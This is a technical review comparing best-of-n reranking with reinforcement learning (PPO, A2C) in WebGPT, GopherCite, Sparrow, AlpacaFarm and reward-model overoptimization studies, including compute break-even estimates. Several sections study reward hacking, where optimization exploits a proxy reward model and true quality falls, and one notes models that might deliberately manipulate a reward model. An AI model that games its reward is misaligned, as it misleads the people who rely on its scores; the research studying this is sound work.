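The weakest part of the search was deciding when to stop training. The team set a KL budget, a limit on how far the model could drift from the starting model over an episode, and used the reward model's score at that budget to choose the stopping point. For the 175B model, it used human evaluations to compare only "a couple of" budgets, and the chosen run stopped after 18 iterations at about 12 nats. Best-of-64 is at most 3.2 nats from the starting model, and reaching 12 nats by reranking would take about 440,000 answers per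 question. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) later measured in detail how quality can rise and then fall as PPO moves a model further from its starting point. If that happened here, comparing so few budgets could easily have missed the peak.

It isn't clear whether the run stopped before or after true quality peaked. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that, in settings such as summarization, PPO could typically reach around 10 nats before true quality began to decline. By that standard, 12 nats is slightly too far. But a summary has fewer than 48 tokens, while a WebGPT episode has several hundred, spread over dozens of commands. Twelve nats is therefore a much smaller change per token in WebGPT, and PPO might have gained from more training.

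A bug makes the results for smaller models less useful. The finished reward models used a moving average of their weights from training, which tends to give a steadier model. At the 760M and 13B sizes, best-of-n used the averaged reward models, but PPO accidentally trained against the unaveraged ones. The team also put less effort into tuning at those sizes. The bug didn't affect the 175B run that produced the 58%.

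That run also normalized the advantages and made each update on a batch of 512 completions, which match two of the three ingredients that Xu and colleagues identified as important in 2024. It used a separate network for the value function, which had helped in summarization. The PPO model beat its starting model, whereas the weak PPO baseline on TL;DR barely beat its own. A better-tuned run might have narrowed the gap to best-of-64, but there is no sign that the implementation was broken.

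The researchers also tuned the starting model. They chose its number of training passes by reward-model score rather than the usual loss on held-out demonstrations, and settled on three for the 175B size. They used human evaluations to tune the sampling temperature and chose 0.8. This tuning closed much of the early gap to PPO, probably because part of PPO's advantage came from making the model less random, which a lower temperature does without any training.

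### The break-even point between training and inference

PPO uses its extra compute once, during training, while best-of-64 uses extra compute on every question. After enough questions, PPO must use less compute in total, and the WebGPT paper contains nearly everything needed to estimate how many questions that takes.

PPO training ran for 18 iterations, each with 256 parallel browsers taking 256 steps, so the model wrote

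T = 18 × 256 × 256 = 1,179,648 completions.

A completion is one command, or a piece of at most 64 tokens from a longer quotation or answer. Best-of-n adds n − 1 episodes per question. If an episode has L completions, PPO's sampling becomes cheaper after

Q = T / ((n − 1) · L) questions.

The WebGLM paper provides counts from 272 questions whose WebGPT episodes OpenAI had published. The 175B model took about 34 browsing actions per question, including three or four quotations of around 125 tokens each. Each quotation fills about two completions, and a 200-token answer would fill four, so L is roughly 40 completions per episode. With n = 64, Q is about 470 questions.

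The number of completions is a reasonable proxy for computation. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) uses the standard estimate of 2N arithmetic operations per token, read or written, for a model with N parameters to estimate the computation for sampled answers. A browsing action averages 17 written tokens, but the model first reads page text and a summary that probably run to hundreds of tokens. Most of the computation therefore goes into reading, which happens once per completion.

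Sampling is the smaller part of PPO's compute, however. For each token, the starting model also computes a probability for the KL penalty and the value network makes a prediction, each using 2N operations. Updating a network takes about 6N operations per token, because the backward pass takes roughly twice as many as the forward pass, and PPO updates both the policy and the value network. If the value network is as large as the policy, the total is 18N, nine times as much as sampling alone. The ratio in GPU time would be lower, because generating tokens one at a time uses the hardware less efficiently than processing a whole text at once. Failed and exploratory runs increase the total again.

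After 470 questions, or 4,200 with updates included, PPO has used less compute in total than the best-of-n system, but people would still choose PPO's answers only 39% of the time. A fair comparison needs a best-of-n system of about PPO's quality, which the earlier approximation puts at n = 4. The table uses L = 40 throughout, and the 68% is the only measured preference.

| PPO compared with | Preference over starting model | Extra episodes per question | Break-even, sampling only | Break-even with updates |
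|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 68% | 63 | 470 questions | 4,200 |
| Best-of-16 | about 64% | 15 | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Best-of-4 | about 58% | 3 | 9,800 | 88,000 |

A popular assistant would quickly exceed even the largest of these numbers, but a research team that needs good answers to a few hundred test questions would not, so reranking was the sensible choice for such a team. Nakano and colleagues similarly described reinforcement learning as useful when inference compute is more limited.

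WebGPT also examined how best to divide a fixed inference budget between a larger model and more samples. A moderate amount of reranking was generally best, and that amount increased with the budget. The three recommended systems were the 760M model with best-of-4, the 13B model with best-of-16 and the 175B model with best-of-64. If compute is proportional to parameters times samples, the 13B system uses only about a fifth more than a single answer from the 175B model. That it was among the efficient choices implies that it scored at least as well. The paper did not make this comparison for PPO models, so alternatives such as a 13B PPO model with best-of-4 remain untested.

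Break-even figures vary a great deal with the task. *ML-Agent* (2025) describes a small language agent for machine-learning engineering that cost $323 to prepare, including $29 for reinforcement learning. Prompted models cost more per run, so the agent typically recovered that sum within a few thousand runs. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) calculates the break-even point for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator that other researchers had trained with a version of GRPO to draw what a prompt specifies. Training took about 2,000 GPU-hours, and best-of-16 used 16.4 times as much GPU time per prompt as one image from the trained model, so the two approaches broke even after about 267,000 prompts. That is some 60 times the WebGPT figure with updates, partly because training took longer relative to the time needed for one output and partly because best-of-16 adds fewer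 samples than best-of-64.

Bhatnagar also compared the quality of the two methods, which a break-even figure leaves out. Over 398 prompts, people judged the image picked by best-of-16 correct 70.4% of the time and a single image from the trained model correct 75.9% of the time. The gap came from prompts that specified a position, such as one object left of another, where best-of-16 trailed by 37 points. Even a person looking through eight images from the original model found a correct one for only 52% of those prompts. On all other prompts, best-of-16 was level or slightly ahead. Waiting for the break-even point therefore makes sense for those other prompts, but when position mattered, the trained model was worth using from the first prompt.

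The result also depended on the judge. Best-of-16 trailed by 10.8 points under an automatic judge built like the training reward, about twice the gap that people saw, but led by half a point under a judge built like the model that picked the images. Reranking and reinforcement learning also combined well in this experiment, unlike in WebGPT. When both automatic judges had to approve an image, best-of-16 raised the trained model's score from 68.0% to 77.8%, compared with 58.8% for best-of-16 on the original model. This experiment used different models for the training reward and for picking images, whereas WebGPT used one reward model for both. That difference is consistent with Nakano's suggestion that PPO had already used up much of what the reward model could offer, but images and researched answers differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm it.

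## GopherCite and Sparrow, 2022

In 2022 DeepMind built two question-answering systems, GopherCite and Sparrow, and tested reranking with and without reinforcement learning. The results were more mixed than those of Nakano and colleagues, who had found that PPO added hardly anything once the models with and without it each got 64 attempts.

DeepMind trained both GopherCite and Sparrow with advantage actor-critic (A2C) rather than PPO. A2C is an older algorithm that works much like PPO but doesn't limit the size of each update.

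### One reward model for both methods

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) described GopherCite, a version of the 280B language model Gopher that backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. The system sent the user's question to Google Search and gave the model the pages that came back, so the model did no browsing itself.

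People judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply, and whether it was supported, meaning that its quotation was enough to show that all of it was true. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does and supported this with a quotation from a page, so the answer was supported but not plausible. The main measure was the share of answers that were both plausible and supported. Unlike a win rate, it doesn't require a second set of answers for comparison.

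Menick and colleagues fine-tuned the starting model on 5,151 answers that Gopher had written and people had approved. They stopped after only 60 steps, partly to preserve variety in the model's output, which also helps reranking. A 7B reward model, trained on 33,242 comparisons, supplied the reward for A2C and picked the best of n answers.

The reinforcement learning ran for only 520 steps of at most 64 answers each, or about 33,000 answers in all, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had used a million summaries. Best-of-64 generates 63 extra answers per question, so it reaches 33,000 extra answers after about 530 questions. The reported tuning covered two strengths of the KL penalty and two penalties for malformed quotations, so a longer or better-tuned run might have gained more.

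### Human ratings with and without reranking

The researchers used two sets of test questions. NaturalQuestions contains search queries that can often be answered with a single name, and ELI5 contains questions that need an explanation. The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both supported and plausible, with 90% intervals.

| Test questions | Model | One answer | Reranked |
|---|---|---|---|
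| NaturalQuestions (115) | Supervised | 50.4 ± 7.7 | 80.0 ± 6.1 (best of 64) |
| NaturalQuestions (115) | Reinforcement-learned | 60.9 ± 7.5 | 74.8 ± 6.7 (best of 64) |
| ELI5 (121) | Supervised | 36.4 ± 7.2 | 57.9 ± 7.4 (best of 64) |
| ELI5 (121) | Reinforcement-learned | 46.3 ± 7.5 | 66.9 ± 7.0 (best of 16) |

With one answer per question, reinforcement learning produced twelve more good answers on each set, a gain of about ten percentage points. If the ratings are independent, each gain has a standard error of more than six points, so neither would be convincing alone. The average of the two gains is a little more than two standard errors above zero. Reranking the supervised model helped much more, adding 29.6 points on NaturalQuestions and 21.5 on ELI5.

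On NaturalQuestions, reinforcement learning improved results without reranking but gave no visible gain once both models' answers were reranked. The reranked reinforcement-learned model had six fewer good answers than the reranked supervised one, but this difference is well within the noise, so the data don't show that reinforcement learning did harm.

On ELI5 the reinforcement-learned model kept a nine-point lead with a quarter as many samples. The sample counts differ because Menick and colleagues reported results at the count that worked best for the leading system on each set, which probably inflates the 66.9% slightly. The difference doesn't explain the ranking, though, because the reinforcement-learned model led on ELI5 at every count they tried.

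Another test did use 64 samples for both models. Raters compared each model's ELI5 answers with top-rated Reddit answers that cited sources. They preferred the reinforcement-learned model's answers 42.9% of the time and the supervised model's 41.7%, each with an interval of about seven points either way. The two models tied, but raters often chose based on an answer's structure, so the test could have missed a difference in how well the quotations supported the claims.

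### When the gains add up

One way to define "adding up" is to convert each percentage to log-odds, as with WebGPT's win rates, and add the separate gains from reranking and reinforcement learning. This predicts 67% for the combination on ELI5, where the result was 66.9%. It predicts 86% on NaturalQuestions, about 11 points above the result. Human-written answers with human-chosen evidence scored only 83.5% on NaturalQuestions, so 86% may have been unachievable, but an upper limit can't explain why the combination scored below reranking alone.

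Menick and colleagues suggested two reasons for the shortfall. One was that the sampled answers had become less varied, which Nakano and colleagues had also suspected in WebGPT. The other was that reinforcement learning had focused mostly on ELI5, with four of its questions for every one from NaturalQuestions.

The reward model's data had the opposite balance, with about 54% of comparisons from NaturalQuestions and 16% from ELI5. It therefore probably ranked answers more accurately on NaturalQuestions, leaving less for reinforcement learning to add. The choice of raters may also have mattered. NaturalQuestions answers were judged by raters from the same pool that supplied the reward model's training comparisons, while new raters judged ELI5. A reward model should best predict the preferences of the raters it learned from, which helps most when the system uses it to choose among 64 answers.

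The system spread its samples over several search results and showed the model one page at a time, so the samples kept some variety even if reinforcement learning narrowed the model's answers. Reranking could therefore reject a poor page as well as a poor answer. If a loss of variety caused the shortfall on NaturalQuestions, that loss must have been among answers based on the same page.

The results on ELI5 showed some sign of overoptimization. As the number of samples grew, the model trained with reinforcement learning gave a smaller share of plausible answers. The reward model may have been selecting answers like the one about strawberries, which had a good quotation but a poor explanation. That would also explain why best-of-16 was the better choice.

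Menick and colleagues thought their findings agreed with WebGPT's. Their NaturalQuestions results do, but most of WebGPT's questions came from ELI5, where GopherCite did better with reinforcement learning and reranking together than with either alone. The type of question therefore can't fully explain when reinforcement learning helps a reranked system.

### Sparrow's two objectives

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, extended the approach to conversation. Their dialogue agent, Sparrow, was based on the 70B language model Chinchilla and could search the web or answer directly. The researchers wanted it to give answers people preferred and to follow 23 rules, such as not making threats, not offering financial advice and not pretending to have a body.

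These aims needed separate reward models. The preference model learned from about 73,000 comparisons, nearly a third of them from GopherCite. The rule model learned mainly from conversations in which people tried to make a system break a particular rule. DeepMind collected 14,576 of these and used 70% for training.

For best-of-8, Sparrow wrote four answers directly and four based on search results, then returned the one with the highest value of

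σ(r − r̄) · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(1/m),

where r is the answer's preference score, r̄ is the average preference score on validation data, and pᵢ is the estimated probability that Sparrow has followed rule i.

A2C used the same kinds of score but added them. Its reward was the normalized preference reward plus the normalized average rule reward, minus a small penalty for each token. It also used a second preference model, trained only on answers without evidence. Training and reranking therefore optimized slightly different objectives, whereas GopherCite had used one reward model for both.

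### Preference and rule-breaking

Raters chose their preferred answer from three, one from the system under test and two from versions of Chinchilla given only a written prompt. One prompted version always searched and the other never did. A system no better than these would win about a third of the time. The test set had 200 user messages, half from ELI5 and half from conversations in which people asked factual questions. Raters agreed on the best answer 67% of the time, ignoring ties.

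To measure rule-breaking, a person tried in conversation to make the system break one of 18 rules, then judged whether it had. The system that combined reinforcement learning with best-of-8 did best on both measures and broke the targeted rule in 8% of these conversations. Glaese and colleagues reported the other rates in charts with 68% intervals.

Reranking improved the preference rates of the prompted, supervised and reinforcement-learned models. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning reduced rule-breaking compared with the prompted model. The researchers concluded that reranking and reinforcement learning were complementary.

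Reranking might improve preference more than rule-following partly because its formula penalizes a single violation lightly. If an answer is certain to follow 22 rules but has only a 1% chance of following the 23rd, its rule factor is 0.01^(1/23), or 0.82, so an almost certain violation lowers its score by only 18%. If people would choose that answer over an average one 61% of the time, it ties with an average answer that breaks no rules. Best-of-8 could therefore return a rule-breaking answer that was only modestly more appealing.

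Reinforcement learning could make the same trade, depending on its reward. In a version without search or reranking, training on the preference reward alone made answers much more popular than the prompted model's but also increased rule-breaking. Adding the rule reward or training on adversarial conversations reduced violations, and doing both reduced them most. Many of the raters who supplied preferences had never worked on the rule tasks, so they may have chosen rule-breaking answers without realizing it. A system could also fail in the opposite way, by avoiding violations through declining every question, which would make it useless.

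A test for social stereotypes showed a drawback of reinforcement learning that neither main measure covered. On questions where the correct answer was "I don't know", the prompted model was right 87% of the time and the model trained with reinforcement learning 65%. The latter guessed more often, and its wrong guesses tended to follow the stereotype.

### The quality of Sparrow's evidence

Glaese and colleagues also applied GopherCite's measure, the share of answers that were both supported and plausible, to turns where raters wanted a factual answer. Their paper calls the error bars 90% intervals, but the values match one standard error, so the table below gives recalculated 90% intervals. The last column is the product of the two percentages before it, which is the share of all these turns that got a supported and plausible answer with evidence.

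| System | Rated answers | Supported and plausible, when evidence was shown | Turns with evidence | Supported and plausible, all factual turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one answer | 286 | 57% ± 5 | 84% | 48% |
| Prompted, best of 8 | 345 | 71% ± 4 | 88% | 62% |
| Supervised, best of 8 | 364 | 76% ± 4 | 91% | 69% |
| Reinforcement-learned, best of 2 | 297 | 68% ± 4 | 87% | 59% |
| Reinforcement-learned, best of 8 | 220 | 78% ± 5 | 84% | 66% |

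Every reinforcement-learned system in the table also uses reranking. During A2C training, the choice of whether to search was random, so the model didn't learn when to search. At test time, it wrote one answer with evidence and one without, and the reward models chose between them. Its 11-point lead over the single supervised answer therefore includes some benefit from reranking.

With eight answers each, the model trained with reinforcement learning was two points ahead of the supervised one, and the standard error of that difference is about 3.6 points. This result is therefore weaker evidence that the methods are complementary than the preference test.

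The order is reversed in the last column because the supervised system showed evidence more often. A system that shows evidence only when it has a good quotation can score higher on the first measure while giving fewer supported answers overall. The three-point gap in the last column is within the noise, though, and some answers were better without evidence. When Sparrow showed none on a turn where raters had wanted it, about half the time they decided after reading the answer that it wasn't needed.

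A direct comparison of the two DeepMind systems also gave results that varied by measure. On GopherCite's ELI5 questions, raters judged 54% of answers from Sparrow with best-of-4 to be supported and plausible, compared with 59% from GopherCite with best-of-16, with intervals of more than seven points either way. But they preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time, with a 90% interval of 56% to 70%. The first measure only checks whether an answer meets a minimum standard, and raters can still prefer one of two answers that both meet it.

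GopherCite's 59% is about eight points below the 66.9% that the same system had scored a few months earlier on the same test set, under the same rating procedure. The drop may be due to chance or to different raters, but it is nearly as large as the nine-point lead on ELI5 that had suggested GopherCite's gains from reranking and reinforcement learning add up.

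## Measuring overoptimization with a synthetic judge, 2022

With about a hundred test questions, DeepMind's human ratings could barely distinguish systems nine points apart. Measuring quality at dozens of levels of optimization would have taken far more ratings than anyone could afford. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a model in place of human raters. They ran best-of-n and PPO against the same reward models, continued past the point where quality began to fall, and fitted a formula to each curve.

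### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a 6B reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project on following written instructions, and treated its score, the gold score, as true quality. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. After holding back a tenth of the labels, they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a proxy's score with best-of-n and with PPO, and used the gold score to check whether the answers had improved.

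Most experiments used a 1.2B starting model. The researchers shifted the scores so that this model's average score was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. A gold score of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the starting model's average.

This design controlled several factors that could not be held fixed in the human studies. Both methods started from the same model, optimized the same proxies and were scored by the same, perfectly consistent judge. Scoring another answer cost almost nothing, so the researchers could test best-of-n up to n = 60,000 and vary the proxy's size and training data separately.

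PPO ran mostly on default settings and without a KL penalty. In a side experiment, adding the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model but did not change the gold score at that distance. The penalty improved quality no more than stopping training early would have, although Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended heavily on PPO's settings.

### Two formulas for the rise and fall

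The formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized answers and the starting model's. The gold score R is

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The logarithm is natural. The coefficients α and β are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods and also depend on the proxy. Roughly, α measures how much quality the method gains per unit of distance, and β how quickly that gain erodes. (This β has nothing to do with the KL coefficient in PPO's reward.)

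Gao and colleagues found these forms by trial and error, so the fit alone is modest evidence for them. The best-of-n form has stronger support because they chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning form has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very light training.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its derivative, α − 2βd, is zero. This occurs at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the maximum.) The published coefficients appear only in charts, so this example uses illustrative values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The peak is then at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, with a gold score of 0.8. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n ≈ 147.

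| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.79 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Sixteen answers give 90% of the possible gain, and the last 83 answers before the peak add only 0.01. A developer who stops well short of the peak loses little quality and saves most of the computation.

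The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the formula holds, a PPO run that continues for twice as many steps as it took to reach the peak loses 39% of its peak gain, whatever the coefficients (the remaining share is 2(1 − log 2)), whereas doubling n at the peak in the table loses less than 1%. Real projects have no gold score for deciding when to stop, so the smaller loss is a practical argument for best-of-n, even if PPO's peak is higher.

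Larger proxies improved both methods. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For PPO, α hardly changed and β fell, so the peak came further from the initial policy. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

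Gao and colleagues linked α and β to different kinds of error in the proxy. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the two have equal variance, then half of any gain in the score is real and half is noise. This kind of error affects α, and it makes quality rise more slowly than the proxy score suggests but never makes it fall. Quality falls only if there is another kind of error. For example, a proxy may learn to reward length from data in which longer answers were better, then keep rewarding it after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues attributed most of β to failures like this on answers unlike those in the training data.

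The difference in shape between the two formulas may not mean much. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted the reinforcement learning form to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the measure of quality. It fitted well, but the best-of-n form, a quadratic in d, had about the same error.

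### Why KL divergence misleads across methods

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, as it had in the summarization project. Doubling n adds at most 0.7 nats, while doubling the number of PPO steps roughly quadruples the KL divergence. When the two methods are compared at equal KL, PPO looks worse at first because it has improved less, and better later because it has overoptimized less.

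The curves look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, which both methods were trying to raise. Early on, PPO needed a somewhat higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher. This favors PPO, especially since PPO generates only one answer per question and the proxies were trained on the unoptimized policy's answers, which should have helped best-of-n. The result differs from WebGPT's human evaluation, where best-of-64 clearly beat PPO. One possible reason is that Gao and colleagues could measure PPO's whole curve and find its peak, while the WebGPT team had human ratings for only a couple of stopping points.

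Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare how much different methods have optimized. Some changes to a model increase KL without affecting either score, like the harmless narrowing that may have inflated PPO's distance in the summarization project. A small, targeted change can also alter behavior greatly while adding little KL. Within one method the measure still works well, which is why the curves fit so closely.

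A later experiment on the TL;DR summaries shows that how far a model can safely move from its starting point depends on where the reward model is wrong. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) retrained a reward model to lower the scores of the answers that best-of-n picked, relative to a reference model's answers, while still predicting the human choices in its data. PPO trained on this reward without a KL penalty moved far from the starting point and still wrote good summaries. The retrained reward model also raised best-of-n's win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%.

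### What the gold score leaves out

The judge in these experiments was also a learned model, with faults of its own. The paper includes best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", chosen using a 12-million-parameter proxy. Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of "A sponge", even though most people would call the sponge the right answer.

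The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, not any gap between the gold model and what people want. The proxies and the gold model also shared the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have shared blind spots. If so, the real decline in quality would be steeper than the measured one. The synthetic labels also excluded the noise that arises when real labelers disagree with each other or contradict themselves.

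Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of starting model, 1.2B and 6B, which is too few to establish a trend. The larger model gained less from optimization because it started higher, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller model's. The researchers advised caution in extrapolating to models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model. All the published curves come from the InstructGPT setup, though its prompts covered a broad range of written instructions. The researchers said they saw visually similar results in WebGPT's environment but did not publish them.

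### When more answers make the result worse

Since 2025 several groups have tried to derive the rise and fall of best-of-n instead of fitting it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bounded how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

C/n + ε√n.

Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers. C measures how poorly the base model covers good answers. It is the ratio of an answer's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the base model, averaged over the comparison policy's answers. C/n shrinks as n grows because more draws make the pool more likely to contain a good answer.

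The other term grows with n because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as before. If the reward model's mean squared error is ε² on ordinary answers, it can be as high as nε² on selected ones, which gives a root-mean-square error of ε√n. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, both terms equal 0.1 at n = 100. At n = 10,000 the error term reaches 1, the full range of the reward, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

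Huang and colleagues also proved that some cases do get this bad, but the losses measured in 2022 were much milder. In the fitted formula, the loss is βd², or β times the KL divergence, so it grows only with log n. Going from 1,000 to 60,000 answers multiplies that loss by 1.7, while √n grows almost eightfold. The worst case requires the reward model's errors to be concentrated on rare answers that it scores very highly, and the proxies' errors were evidently more spread out.

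The paper's experiments used math problems with known answers, so the results don't depend on whether a synthetic judge is reliable. The base model was Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and n was 8,192. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (harder ones). The "pessimistic" columns show an alternative method that the researchers proposed. It rejects answers that score below a threshold and picks one of the rest at random, with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold, so it doesn't always choose the top-scoring answer.

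| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The uncertainties are about one point on GSM8K and four on MATH. With the weakest reward model, picking the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers to a GSM8K problem was worse than picking one at random. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n still did far better than the base model, though a smaller n might have improved the results further. The comparison also favored the pessimistic method, because the researchers chose its best setting but left n at 8,192.

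Adam Block, who worked on that paper, returned to the question a year later in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). They observed that best-of-n with a well-chosen n had mostly done better than the pessimistic method in practice, or had needed fewer samples. They objected to measuring a reward model by its squared error, because doubling every score changes that error but not the answer that best-of-n picks. When they measured quality by win rate, and the reward model by how often it orders two typical answers wrongly, they proved that best-of-n with the right n is optimal. Too large an n still does harm under their assumptions.

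The right n depends on the highest scores, which ordinary tests of a reward model barely touch. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treated best-of-n as a contest between the top-scoring correct answer and the top-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers one with μ_w and σ_w. Going from one answer to two helps if μ_c is greater than μ_w. With very many answers, the group with the greater spread wins. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones are more spread out, accuracy rises and then falls, with a turnover near

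n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²].

n* is extremely sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. If the means differ by 1, n* is 23 when the standard deviations differ by 0.4 and about 270,000 when they differ by 0.2. Two reward models could therefore be equally good at picking the better of two answers, yet differ by a factor of ten thousand in how many answers can be reranked before overoptimization begins. The formula gives the point where the two top scores are equal on average, so it indicates the scale of the peak, not its exact position.

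The same analysis allows three other outcomes: steady improvement, steady decline, or a fall followed by a rise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the same four. The main change to the 2022 account is that the curve of Gao and colleagues is one case among several, and an average over many prompts can hide the others. Overoptimization by best-of-n remains a risk, but whether it happens at a practical n depends on the reward model and the question.

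Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6B to 4B and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also explained why quality at first rises with the square root of KL. In their model, true quality is normally distributed across answers with standard deviation σ, and no method that moves K nats from the starting model can gain more than σ√(2K). The number of comparisons, M, sets a second limit, which grows with √log M. In the experiments, the best gold score closely followed √log M, which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy, although log M fitted almost as well. If the peak gain were proportional to √log M, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about a tenth.

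Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern for best-of-n and for a stand-in for reinforcement learning that involved no training. For each prompt, they took 8,192 answers from the starting model and reweighted them by the exponentiated proxy score, which approximates the ideal solution of the KL-penalized problem. Reweighting a fixed pool can't move the distribution more than log 8,192, or about 9 nats, and can't produce an answer outside the pool. PPO can do both, so the finding that PPO's gold score peaks higher than best-of-n's still rests on the 2022 experiment.

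## AlpacaFarm, 2023

Gao and colleagues could follow best-of-n and PPO past their peaks because a model judged all the outputs, but this left open whether people would have agreed. The following year, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford project, tested this by comparing several training methods twice, once with language models standing in for human annotators and once with paid crowdworkers. PPO finished ahead of best-of-n both times, the opposite of WebGPT's result, though neither lead was conclusive. When a single, very consistent annotator supplied all the labels, best-of-n won clearly.

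### One experiment with two sets of annotators

AlpacaFarm used LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, and 42,000 instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Dubois and colleagues made the starting model by fine-tuning LLaMA on 10,000 instructions with answers. They collected comparisons of this model's answers to another 10,000 instructions, set aside 20,000 without answers for methods such as PPO, and kept 2,000 for development.

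Thirteen simulated annotators supplied one set of labels. Five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an earlier OpenAI model. Their prompts also differed, and two told the annotator to prefer longer or shorter answers. The team then flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. For the parallel run, the team hired 16 crowdworkers who had agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of the qualifying questions. The human labels cost about $3,000 and the simulated ones about $60.

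The test set had 805 instructions from five public collections, mostly simple requests such as "What are some toys I can buy my kids for imaginative play?" Judges chose between each system's answer and one from Davinci003. Crowdworkers judged the systems trained on human labels, while the 13 simulated annotators, with the random flips turned off, judged those trained on simulated labels.

| System | Win rate, human labels and judges | Win rate, simulated labels and judges |
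|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1 ± 1.7 | 46.8 ± 1.8 |
| Best-of-n | 50.7 ± 1.8 | 45.0 ± 1.7 |
| Expert iteration | 45.7 ± 1.7 | 41.9 ± 1.7 |
| Starting model | 44.3 ± 1.7 | 36.7 ± 1.7 |

The four systems ranked in the same order in both runs. Across all eleven systems compared, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, but that figure includes easy cases such as GPT-4 at the top and untuned LLaMA at the bottom, so it is weak evidence for the order of two methods a few points apart.

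### How secure PPO's lead was

The margins in the table are one standard error, about what 805 separate yes-or-no judgments would give. If the errors are independent, PPO's lead over best-of-n is 4.4 ± 2.5 points with people and 1.8 ± 2.5 points in simulation. The human result is suggestive, at 1.8 standard errors, and the simulated one is indistinguishable from a tie. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the human win rates imply that people would prefer PPO to best-of-n about 54% of the time. For WebGPT, the same calculation gave a 61% preference for best-of-64 over PPO.

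The errors aren't independent, because both systems answered the same instructions and were compared against the same Davinci003 answers. Both probably won where Davinci003 answered badly. If ρ is the correlation between the two systems' results on an instruction, the standard error of the difference shrinks to about 2.5√(1 − ρ). PPO's lead in the human evaluation would reach two standard errors at ρ = 0.21.

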